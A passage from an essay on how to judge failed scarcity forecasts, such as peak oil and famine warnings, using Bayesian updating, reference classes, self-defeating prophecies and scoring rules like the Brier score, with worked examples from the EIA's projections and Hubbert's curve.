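One success more than makes up for one miss here, because an unsound method rarely succeeds. The last column never falls below 10 percent, no matter how many misses there are, because even an unsound method is sometimes right.

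The calculation applies only to warnings from the same method. If an analyst's curve for world oil fails, and a hydrologist who has measured falling water in wells then warns that they will run dry, the chance that the hydrologist is right should stay at 35 percent, unless the two methods share a weakness. If there is an even chance that both depend on the same faulty assumption, the figure falls to 30 percent, about half the drop for a warning from the same method. For example, Ehrlich's famine forecast failed badly, but his later predictions about carbon dioxide and warming, which rested on measurements and physics unrelated to grain harvests in India, came true.

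The table also assumes that each miss is a separate test of the method. Often it isn't. Bentley and colleagues listed 15 forecasts that put the peak in world oil production between 2004 and 2020, and for total liquids all 15 were wrong. But many of these forecasters worked from similar estimates of ultimate recovery, and hardly any foresaw shale. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations a group of related ones is worth:

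n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of observations and ρ the correlation between them. With 15 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5 (an illustrative value), the answer is about 1.9. At that correlation, even a thousand failed forecasts would count for no more than two.

### What does a miss count against?

A failed forecast should reduce trust in a forecaster most when the forecaster was very confident. If a forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance and it does not happen, the odds favoring that forecaster over someone who gives every event a 50 percent chance fall by a factor of 1.25 (0.5/0.4). If the forecaster had said 98 percent, the odds would fall by a factor of 25 (0.5/0.02). Deffeyes wrote that nothing plausible could postpone the oil peak until 2009, and Ehrlich that nothing could prevent mass starvation in the 1970s, so both should have lost a great deal of trust.

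A forecasting method can be partly right. Inman complains that most of Hubbert's followers and critics treated him as an oracle to believe or dismiss, without examining how he reached his forecasts. Those who did examine his methods could see that his date for the peak in American oil production was good, but his estimate of ultimate recovery was too low and his projected decline too steep. If a forecaster corrects those errors before the next result is known, the old misses count less against the new forecast because it uses a different method.

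Deming concludes more broadly from Hubbert's errors that peak oil theory as a whole failed. He treats April 20, 2020, when the price of an American oil futures contract fell to about $30 below zero, as the theory's symbolic death. But he also explains that the pandemic had cut demand and filled the storage tanks. That could have happened even if oil production had already peaked, so the negative price is not evidence for or against the theory.

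One more failed forecast barely changes the failure rate of a large group of similar warnings. If 15 of 20 have failed, another failure raises the rate from 75 to 76 percent.

Optimists and pessimists agree that the Earth's crust holds a limited amount of oil, and both would expect some forecasters to get the date wrong, so a missed date is not evidence against that limit. By the same reasoning, the fact that oil is finite does not support any particular date.

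### The choice of class decides the answer

Suppose a geologist warns that a country's oil production will soon peak. The warning belongs to several classes at once, and their records differ.

| Class | Record | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion dates in *The Limits to Growth* that have passed, assuming five times the reserves | None of 8 came true | 0% |
| World oil peaks forecast for 2004 to 2020, in Bentley and colleagues' list | None of 15 came true for total liquids | 0% |
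| Oil-producing regions in Brandt's study | 74 of 139 were past their peak | 53% |

The bottom row is the most relevant, although it counts peaks instead of warnings and can't show whether this geologist has the right date. Oil from new places helped prove the world forecasts wrong, but it doesn't refill one country's fields. New techniques might raise that country's output, as they did in the United States, so the geologist also needs to say whether the country has promising shale.

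A good class therefore groups cases by what made earlier forecasts succeed or fail, and people should choose it before they count the results. Landau-Taylor's class is too broad by this standard. Coal shortages and nuclear winter are both frightening, but an error about coal seams has no bearing on how high soot from a nuclear war would rise. A class can also be too narrow, with only two or three cases. When several reasonable classes give very different answers, the record of past forecasts is a weak guide, and evidence about the resource itself should count for more.

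### The coffee argument

Some people treat a single failed warning as if it were a whole reference class. In a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander examined the popular argument that warnings about AI are wrong because people once wrongly feared that coffee would cause great harm. He compares this to inferring that AI is a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

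Alexander tries several ways to rescue the argument. The coffee case might be meant to remind people of many other false alarms. But people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, so the reminder helps only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, which nobody has shown. Or the case might be a sample from the record, and then its value as evidence depends on how the speaker found it. Someone who searches for a false alarm will always find one, so finding it is almost no evidence, while a case drawn at random would be weak evidence. Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This doesn't show that any other supposedly impossible machine is possible.

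The essay's readers offered better versions of the argument. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that people are applying a rule that threats seldom materialise when those who announce them stand to gain. That is a good reason to discount a salesman's claims, but it cannot refute evidence that others have checked. Another reader discusses the complaint that young people have no respect, which is often attributed to Plato, though other readers say the usual quotation is fake. If every generation makes the same complaint in the same words, the complaint probably depends on how old people see the young rather than on how the young behave. This is Landau-Taylor's argument again, and it requires showing that people issue such warnings regardless of the facts.

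Alexander is right about the coffee case, but he underrates unselected records. He thinks even a fair sample would add little, since people usually have much better evidence about whether something is dangerous. That is true of a drug after large trials, but less true of a fifty-year forecast, where the direct evidence may be a model that nobody has been able to test. He also notes that coffee was an odd choice, because people once feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and they did help revolutionaries organise.

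### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Landau-Taylor lists dirty rivers, smog and damage to the ozone layer among the dangers that industry overcame. He also writes that most wealthy countries made the necessary equipment compulsory. If people prevented a disaster because someone warned them, the warning should count as a success.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described a healthy bank that fails because depositors hear a false rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. In a footnote, he called the opposite, a forecast that defeats itself, a "suicidal prophecy". Merton points out that predictions about Halley's comet can't fulfil or defeat themselves, because they don't alter its orbit. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that warnings about pandemics, floods and new technologies probably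 make disaster less likely, since officials and the public respond to them. Scarcity forecasts are a mixture, because a warning can change how much oil people drill for and burn but not how much is in the rock.

Merton warned that after a bank run, whoever predicted the collapse will cite it as proof of having been right all along. A failed forecaster can misuse the idea of a suicidal prophecy in the same way, by citing the absence of a disaster as proof that the warning worked. To justify this claim, the forecaster needs evidence that people acted because of the warning, that they acted early enough and on a large enough scale to explain the difference between forecast and outcome, and that the disaster would otherwise have happened. The last point is the hardest to show and requires either a well-tested model of what would have happened without the action or a comparison with places that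 did nothing.

The warning about the ozone layer meets these conditions. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs. The treaty named the chemicals, and their concentrations in the air later fell.

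In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which ozone-depleting emissions had kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2065, that world had lost about two-thirds of its ozone, and people in Washington could get sunburnt in five minutes. The exact figure depends on the assumed growth rate, which is uncertain because some countries had restricted spray cans before the Montreal Protocol. But laboratory work and atmospheric measurements had already confirmed the chemistry, so the conclusion does not rest on the simulation alone. Richard Stolarski, a co-author, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work so well.

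The ozone layer is now recovering. The United Nations' weather agency reports that the 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026). The ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. Weather also affects the hole's size in any one year, so the long decline in CFCs is better evidence than a single good season.

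The year 2000 computer bug is a less clear case. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on January 1. But the bug was real. Engineers who set clocks forward saw systems fail, and in England a hospital computer that nobody had fixed miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

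Countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less for Y2K than the United States did, but they also had few problems. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten remembers expecting serious damage because about half of small businesses had done nothing, and is still puzzled that they escaped it. Another suggests that these businesses used standard software that its makers had already fixed. If so, unprepared firms benefited from other people's repairs, and the comparison is weaker evidence against the forecasters. The repairs probably prevented many failures in banks and other organisations with their own software, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they prevented a general collapse.

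### Did warnings prevent famine or an oil peak?

*The Population Bomb* cannot be defended by saying that its warning prompted the action that prevented the famines. India ordered 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, two years before the book appeared and a year before *Famine 1975!*. Ehrlich had also said that no action could prevent the famines, so he could not later credit action without admitting that this part of his forecast was wrong.

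An earlier warning has a better claim to have improved harvests. In 1959 a team sponsored by the Ford Foundation, an American charity, told the Indian government that the country would be far short of grain by the mid-1960s. It recommended concentrating fertiliser, seed and advice in the most promising districts, and India began doing so soon afterwards. But droughts and the threat of losing American food aid also pushed India to change its farming, so nobody can say how much of the later harvests to credit to the report.

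Crookes named a remedy too, but he can't use the excuse for his date, because few wheat farmers had adopted synthetic nitrogen by 1931.

Oil is harder to judge because warnings about depletion and a real shortage came at the same time. France announced its large nuclear programme in March 1974, five months after the Arab embargo began, and the US Congress passed a fuel economy law in 1975. Both were mainly responses to the embargo and the rise in oil prices. But some later policy followed a forecast of depletion. President Carter warned in 1977 that oil was running out, and the next year Congress restricted the use of oil and gas in new power stations.

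These policies were far too small to explain why forecasts of an early world peak failed. In 2002 the US National Research Council estimated that without the improvement in fuel economy since the 1970s, Americans would be using 2.8 million more barrels a day. If the saving had grown steadily from zero in 1975 to that level in 2000, it would total about 13 billion barrels, or roughly six months of world production. Part of that saving was a response to prices rather than to policy.

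A defender could also count the much larger amount of oil that people saved after 1973 because it was expensive, but that would concede the economists' point that higher prices make people use less. World oil production fell after 1979 because buyers used less and OPEC shut in wells that could still produce. The fall therefore doesn't confirm Carter's forecast that production could grow for only six to eight more years. A defender who says that policy prevented the peak also can't claim that it arrived on time.

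### When the date keeps moving

Forecasters who don't claim to have prevented a disaster may say it is merely late. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists are often right to keep a theory after a failed prediction and change one of its supporting assumptions. He called the change progressive if the amended theory predicts something new that turns out to be true, and degenerating if it only explains away the failure. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, proposed an unknown planet and found Neptune close to the predicted place. They also proposed a planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but never found it.

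Bardi likewise keeps the theory of peak oil despite the missed date. He says the data never gave compelling reasons to dismiss it, and blames its rejection on economists' belief in endless growth. The 1998 article did correctly predict a steep rise in oil prices. But to be progressive, the theory would also have needed to predict how much unconventional oil producers could extract and when that output would stop growing. Bardi wrote in 2018 that there were signs the great peak might finally be arriving, but production of total liquids has since reached new highs. The theory has been degenerating, at least in its predictions of the date. Hubbert disliked forecasts that could survive any outcome. Inman recalls that he liked to tell the story of King Croesus, who was promised by the oracle at Delphi that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia, and who attacked and destroyed his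 own.

Forecasters can also have good reasons to move a date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a patient who tries an experimental drug at 100 milligrams, then 250, then 500. Each time, the doctor warns that the dose may be unsafe, and the patient is fine. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had said only that each dose might be the dangerous one. Suppose one theory gives a 2 percent chance of disaster at each step, a rival theory gives none, and the two start out equally likely. After three safe steps, the probability that the first theory is true falls from 50 percent to 48.5 percent.

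Alexander limits this defence to dangers that must arrive eventually and become more likely the longer people continue what they are doing. Cod and groundwater fit as long as people catch or pump more than nature replaces. World oil fits less well, because although every barrel burned brings the end of a fixed stock closer, the amount that people know how to extract has also grown. The reserve-to-production ratio has almost tripled since 1950, so by that measure the danger has been receding.

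Readers of Astral Codex Ten asked when someone who believes that a disaster is inevitable should give up that belief. In one reply's example, a person is 99 percent sure that something will happen within 1,000 days and thinks every day equally likely. After 990 days without it, the person should be only about 50 percent sure that it will happen in the remaining ten, but the chance that it will happen the next day has risen from 0.1 to 5 percent. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, analyse this pattern, in which the next attempt looks more and more promising while hope of ever succeeding fades.

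The same thing happens to a forecaster who was 90 percent sure in 2000 that oil would peak within 30 years and thought each of those years equally likely.

| Years without a peak | Chance of a peak in the time left | Chance of a peak in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3% |
| 10 | 86% | 4% |
| 20 | 75% | 8% |
| 25 | 60% | 12% |
| 29 | 23% | 23% |

This forecaster can honestly sound more urgent every year while becoming less sure of the theory. But someone who keeps extending the forecast period by ten years never has to lower their confidence in the theory. Forecasters can prevent this by stating at the start how the probability of the predicted event is spread over time.

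Alexander replies that strong prior evidence can justify patience. If Fidel Castro had lived to 110, people should still have expected him to die, but at 150 they would have had to consider that he might be immortal. Actuaries can base such a judgement on mortality tables, but oil forecasters have nothing as good. Another reader points out that an old person in average health is less likely to die this year than the tables suggest, because the tables include people who are already ill. Similarly, if finding and extracting another ton of a resource costs no more than it did ten years ago, an imminent peak caused by depletion is less likely than the size of the stock alone would suggest.

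### Acting on an unlikely warning

Even a warning that will probably prove false can justify precautions. Let p be the probability of a shortage, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss that preparing would prevent, and C the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile on average if

p > C / (e × L).

If the loss is 20 times the cost of preparing, and preparing would prevent half of it, preparing is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 10 percent chance of coming true. In the Bayesian example, that chance was 35 percent at first, 25 percent after one miss and 14 percent after three, so preparing is worthwhile in all three cases. If the loss is only seven times the cost, the threshold rises to 29 percent, and preparing is no longer worthwhile after one miss. Hirsch and colleagues make the same kind of argument for starting early on substitutes for oil.

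The formula is easy to abuse because a forecaster can offset any loss of credibility by describing a larger disaster. Alexander acknowledges this and says nobody has a good theory of how small a probability must be before we can ignore it.

Precautions can also do great harm when the warning is false, and C has to include that harm. Deming argues that a false belief in scarce oil led governments to misallocate resources. Australia gave up two decades of iron ore exports because it wrongly feared running short. If the United States had followed the Paddocks' advice and stopped sending grain to India, it could have caused the famine they feared. Governments used the fear of overpopulation to defend forced sterilization, which nobody could undo when the forecast failed.

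The safest precautions are useful even if the forecaster is wrong. Importing countries began building emergency oil stocks after the embargo of 1973. They drew heavily on these stocks when the war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, though they have not needed them for a peak in world oil production.

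## How should long-range scarcity forecasts be scored?

Governments could build emergency oil stocks without deciding which forecaster to trust, but more expensive precautions depend on that decision. A forecaster's record helps with it only if the scoring rules are chosen beforehand. Otherwise, admirers and critics can each pick the year, quantity and comparison that suit them, as they can with Hubbert's forecast of American oil.

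### What a forecast has to state

Many disputes over old forecasts begin because the forecaster left something undefined, often the quantity being forecast. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, American wells produced 11.3 million barrels a day of crude oil and natural gas liquids in 1970, of which 9.6 million were crude. A forecast of 11 million barrels a day of "oil" would have been 3 percent too low if "oil" included natural gas liquids and 15 percent too high if it meant only crude.

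A forecast also needs a deadline. If it predicts a peak, it needs a waiting period too, because nobody can recognise a peak until output has stayed below it for some time. Hubbert's forecast would have been scored as correct by 1980 if he had required output to stay below the record for ten years, but as wrong in 2018 if he had required fifty.

Forecasters should state probabilities as numbers. Bentley and colleagues called a peak in conventional oil before 2020 "probable", which could mean 55 percent or 90 percent, so nobody can say how heavily a miss should count against them. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* quotes a demographer who wants population projections to state their uncertainty explicitly because governments raise taxes and cut benefits based on them.

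The forecaster should also state what price and technology they assumed, and how likely those assumptions are to hold. Otherwise they can blame almost any miss on an assumption that didn't hold.

Finally, readers need to know what would prove the forecast wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives good and bad examples. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, and was about 4 percent too high. But nobody can score a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms would not make up "a significant number of farms" by 2000 without deciding what "large" and "significant" mean. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody publishes the right data, so forecasters should name the data source to be used for scoring.

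An invented forecast that meets all these requirements might read: "There is a 25 percent chance that world crude production, as reported by OPEC and excluding natural gas liquids, will average less than 70 million barrels a day in 2035. I think there is a 20 percent chance that Brent will average over $100 in today's money from 2030 to 2034. If it does, the chance of production averaging below 70 million barrels a day in 2035 is 15 percent. Both production estimates allow for new extraction methods."

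### How to score a probability

The most common measure is the Brier score,

(f − x)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For a forecaster who gives a peak a 90 percent chance:

- if the peak comes, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01;
- if it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

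The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a geologist thinks a peak is 70 percent likely. Saying so gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better. A rule that used the distance between f and x without squaring it would reward exaggeration, because the honest forecast would then have an expected score of 0.42 and the claim of certainty only 0.30.

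The Brier score is lenient towards forecasters who dismiss a disaster that then happens. If a famine happened after one forecaster gave it a 1 percent chance and another gave it 10 percent, their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81, which are fairly close. Their logarithmic scores, calculated as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would be 4.6 and 2.3. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recommend the logarithmic score where missing a catastrophe is the main worry.

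Forecasts of a quantity should come with a range. A standard proper scoring rule for an 80 percent range adds its width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose two people in 2005 had forecast American crude output in 2025, one at 4 to 6 million barrels a day and the other at 3 to 12 million. Output was 13.7 million by the EIA's revised count, so they would score 79 and 26. If output had been 5 million, the narrow range would have scored better, with 2 against 9.

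A score means little until one knows how hard the question was. Forecasters therefore compare it with the score of a naive forecast, such as "no change":

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / naive forecast's error).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as accurate as the naive forecast has a skill of 0, and one less accurate than the naive forecast has a negative skill.

### Hubbert's curve against "no change"

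The table applies this test to Hubbert's higher case, using the logistic curve for 200 billion barrels that peaks in 1970. Amounts are in millions of barrels a day. Crude output in 1956 was about 7.15 million (the U.S. Department of Energy's 7.95 million, less about 0.8 million of natural gas liquids). The 1990 figure also comes from the Department of Energy, and those for 2000 and 2010 come from yearly totals in the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022). The 2025 figure is the EIA's revised 13.7 million, which replaced the 13.6 million in the EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026).

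| Year | Actual output | Hubbert's curve | Error of the curve | Error of "no change from 1956" | Error of "no change from 1970" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | starting point |
| 1990 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 12.6 | 6.6 | 4.1 |

Hubbert's curve was closer to actual production than the 1956 level was only in 1970, but it was closer than the 1970 level in 1990, 2000 and 2010. For those last three years, its skill is −0.96 with the 1956 baseline and 0.38 with the 1970 baseline. Adding 2025 lowers the 0.38 to −0.33.

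Other choices matter as much. In 1985 output was 8.97 million barrels a day, so a forecast that it would stay at its 1970 level was off by 0.6 million, and the curve was off by 2.2 million. If the score for 2025 excludes shale oil, which leaves about 4.0 million barrels a day, the curve is closer than both baselines. Starting the formula from the oil already produced by 1956 puts the curve's peak in 1973, and that curve is about as accurate for 2000 as the 1956 level.

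The 1956 baseline is the fair one for the forecast as Hubbert made it, since nobody then knew how much the country would produce in 1970. But that baseline was close to actual output in 1990 by accident, after output had risen by a third and fallen back. Anyone who had planned for steady production would have been wrong about both the rise and the decline. The 1970 baseline tests whether a planner in that year should have trusted Hubbert's curve or expected output to stay at its record, and the curve was the better guide for most of the next 40 years. To avoid these arguments, a scorer would choose the baseline in advance, score every year, and score the date of the peak separately, because a "no change" forecast cannot predict a peak.

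### The EIA's review of its own projections

Few official forecasters publish their errors as openly as the EIA does. Its 2022 review compares the main projection in each outlook since 1994 with what happened. Projections of American crude production were off by 19.4 percent on average, and about two-thirds of them were too low. Projections of the inflation-adjusted price of imported crude were off by 45.6 percent on average.

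The standard deviation of the errors in crude production projections grows from 6 percent after one year to 16 percent after five years and 21 percent after ten. For prices, the standard deviation after ten years is a factor of 2.2, so one standard deviation either side of an $80 projection spans about $36 to $180.

Such figures could provide a margin of error for new projections, but only if future surprises are no bigger than past ones. The EIA's 2006 *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* put the average error for crude production at about 5 percent. Actual output in 2025 was almost three times the agency's 2005 projection, far outside that margin.

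The test used for Hubbert's forecast can also be applied to the EIA's 2000 outlook. The outlook was 5.5 percent too low for 2010, closer than an assumption of no change from 1999, which would have been 7.4 percent too high. For 2020, the outlook was 53.5 percent too low, and the no-change assumption was closer at 48 percent too low. A forecast can also be accurate for a single year by luck. According to the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2008 Retrospective Review* (2008), the 1985 outlook projected output of 6.53 million barrels a day for 1995. Actual output was 6.56 million, but the same outlook was 9 percent too high for 1990.

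The EIA says its projections depend on assumptions and names oil prices and economic growth as two main sources of error, but wrong price assumptions cannot explain the largest misses. Its 2011 outlook projected the 2014 oil price to within 4 percent, yet put that year's crude output a third too low because the agency underestimated how much drillers could produce at that price.

In 2022 the EIA described its projections as what it believed "would happen" under its assumptions. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) says "could happen", which is harder to score because almost any outcome is possible. The 2026 review also compares outcomes with the EIA's alternative cases. The cases with high and low oil supply generally bracketed actual production, but even those with more oil and faster technical progress underestimated how rapidly production grew. The EIA does not say how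 likely each case is, so readers cannot tell whether the range was too narrow or the outcome was unlikely.

### Which methods do best?

Fiévet and colleagues tested two forecasting methods on the North Sea, using only data up to 2008, and compared the forecasts with production over the next six years. One method fitted a curve to a country's total output, while the other modeled each field separately, which required data on every field. The fitted curve was 19 percent too low for Norway and 16 percent too low for Britain, while the field model was only 2 percent too low for Norway and 5 percent too low for Britain. The curve's forecasts were also unstable. When six more years of data were added, its estimate of Norwegian production from 2014 to 2030 grew fivefold, while the field model's rose by a tenth.

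Field models benefit because errors about individual fields partly cancel out. For the Norwegian field Oseberg, the method would have overestimated future production by about 70 percent in 1999 and underestimated it by 70 percent in 2002.

A test on past data is easier than a real forecast, because the modellers already know the outcome when they design the model. The study's projections of oil imports imply that in 2025 Britain would produce about 0.5 million barrels a day and Norway about 0.7 million. Britain produced roughly 0.6 million, but Norway produced about 1.8 million. Most of the Norwegian error comes from the Johan Sverdrup field, which was not yet producing in 2014. A forecast of no change from that year would have been much more accurate for Norway and slightly less accurate for Britain.

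Economic models usually start from expected demand and assume that producers can meet it, while reserve-based models start from the oil that remains. *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption* compares forecasts of both kinds, from the IEA and from the Association for the Study of Peak Oil (ASPO), which Campbell founded. The table shows their forecasts for 2015 beside actual production in 2014, the last full year before the comparison appeared.

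| Million barrels a day | All liquids | Conventional oil |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2001 | 105 | 86 |
| ASPO, 2001 | 75 | 61.5 |
| IEA, 2006 | 99 | 80 |
| ASPO, 2006 | 85 | 66 |
| No change from 2005 | 85 | 72 |
| Actual | 93 | 71 |

The IEA's 2006 forecast was slightly more accurate than ASPO's for all liquids. ASPO's was more accurate for conventional oil, but a forecast of "no change" was much more accurate than either. Averaging the two organisations' forecasts for all liquids would have worked very well, because one was too high and the other too low. The average was 90 million barrels a day for the 2001 forecasts and 92 million for the 2006 forecasts. Averaging doesn't help when all the forecasts are wrong in the same direction. In 2001 the IEA expected Russia to produce 7.5 million barrels a day of conventional oil in 2015 and ASPO expected 5.5 million, but Russia produced 10.1 million.

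These comparisons are too few to rank the methods conclusively, but they suggest using field data where available, combining forecasts that rest on different assumptions, and always checking the result against a forecast of no change.

### How accurate are experts over decades?

The best evidence on expert judgment over decades comes from politics. Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

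The "no change" baseline was hard to beat because little changed. A forecaster who gives every event a zero chance gets a Brier score equal to the share of events that happen, which over 25 years was 0.12 for nuclear weapons and 0.23 for borders. Tetlock and colleagues also used a baseline that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. It scores about 0.10 for nuclear weapons and 0.17 for borders.

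Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both baselines over 10 and 25 years. Their average score across all periods was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. They were also less prone to false alarms, as 23 percent of the events they considered more than 50 percent likely failed to happen, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. On borders, specialists did no better than the other forecasters, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with time. Even so, the 25-year forecasts of border changes scored about 0.15, slightly better than the true average rate.

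So forecasting 25 years ahead is possible for some questions, but the samples were small and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. Population resembles these questions more than oil does, since most of the adults of 2045 are already alive, while a method like shale drilling can change a country's oil production within a decade.

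Another rare test comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that judges rated fewer than half of them good, timely forecasts, although about 80 percent of those on computers and communications succeeded. Muehlhauser (2016) later reviewed the exercise in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. If "very likely" meant 90 percent and half the forecasts came true, the Brier score would be 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 earned by assigning 50 percent to every forecast.

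Newer work has mostly measured how much forecasters disagree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts of threats to humanity by specialists and by "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on shorter-range questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, and four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. Nobody can score the long-run forecasts yet.

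### Why so few forecasts have a score after ten years

Long-range forecasts are slow to score because an experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. Muehlhauser tried to avoid the wait by looking for old forecasts to score, and commissioned a new study of them. He learned little because most forecasters had been vague or had given no probabilities, and there was rarely a naive forecast for comparison. Tetlock's later and larger forecasting tournaments dealt mostly with events one to six months away.

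The incentives to check old forecasts are also weak. Muehlhauser found that even the sponsors of the best-known long-range studies had apparently never checked them. A forecaster can win attention now for a warning about 2050 and will probably have retired before anyone can test it. Agencies that publish a new outlook every year also draw attention away from their old ones.

Forecasters can shorten the wait by answering the same question for several dates. If the chance of an event is f each year and the years are independent, its chance within T years is

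1 − (1 − f)^T.

A forecaster who sees a steady 3 percent chance of a peak each year should put the chance at 14 percent within five years, 26 percent within ten and 53 percent within 25. Scoring the five-year forecasts across many countries and minerals would soon show whether the forecaster's probabilities were roughly right, but it would show much less about rare surprises. The EIA's 2000 outlook, for example, would have passed such checks for a decade before shale made it badly wrong.
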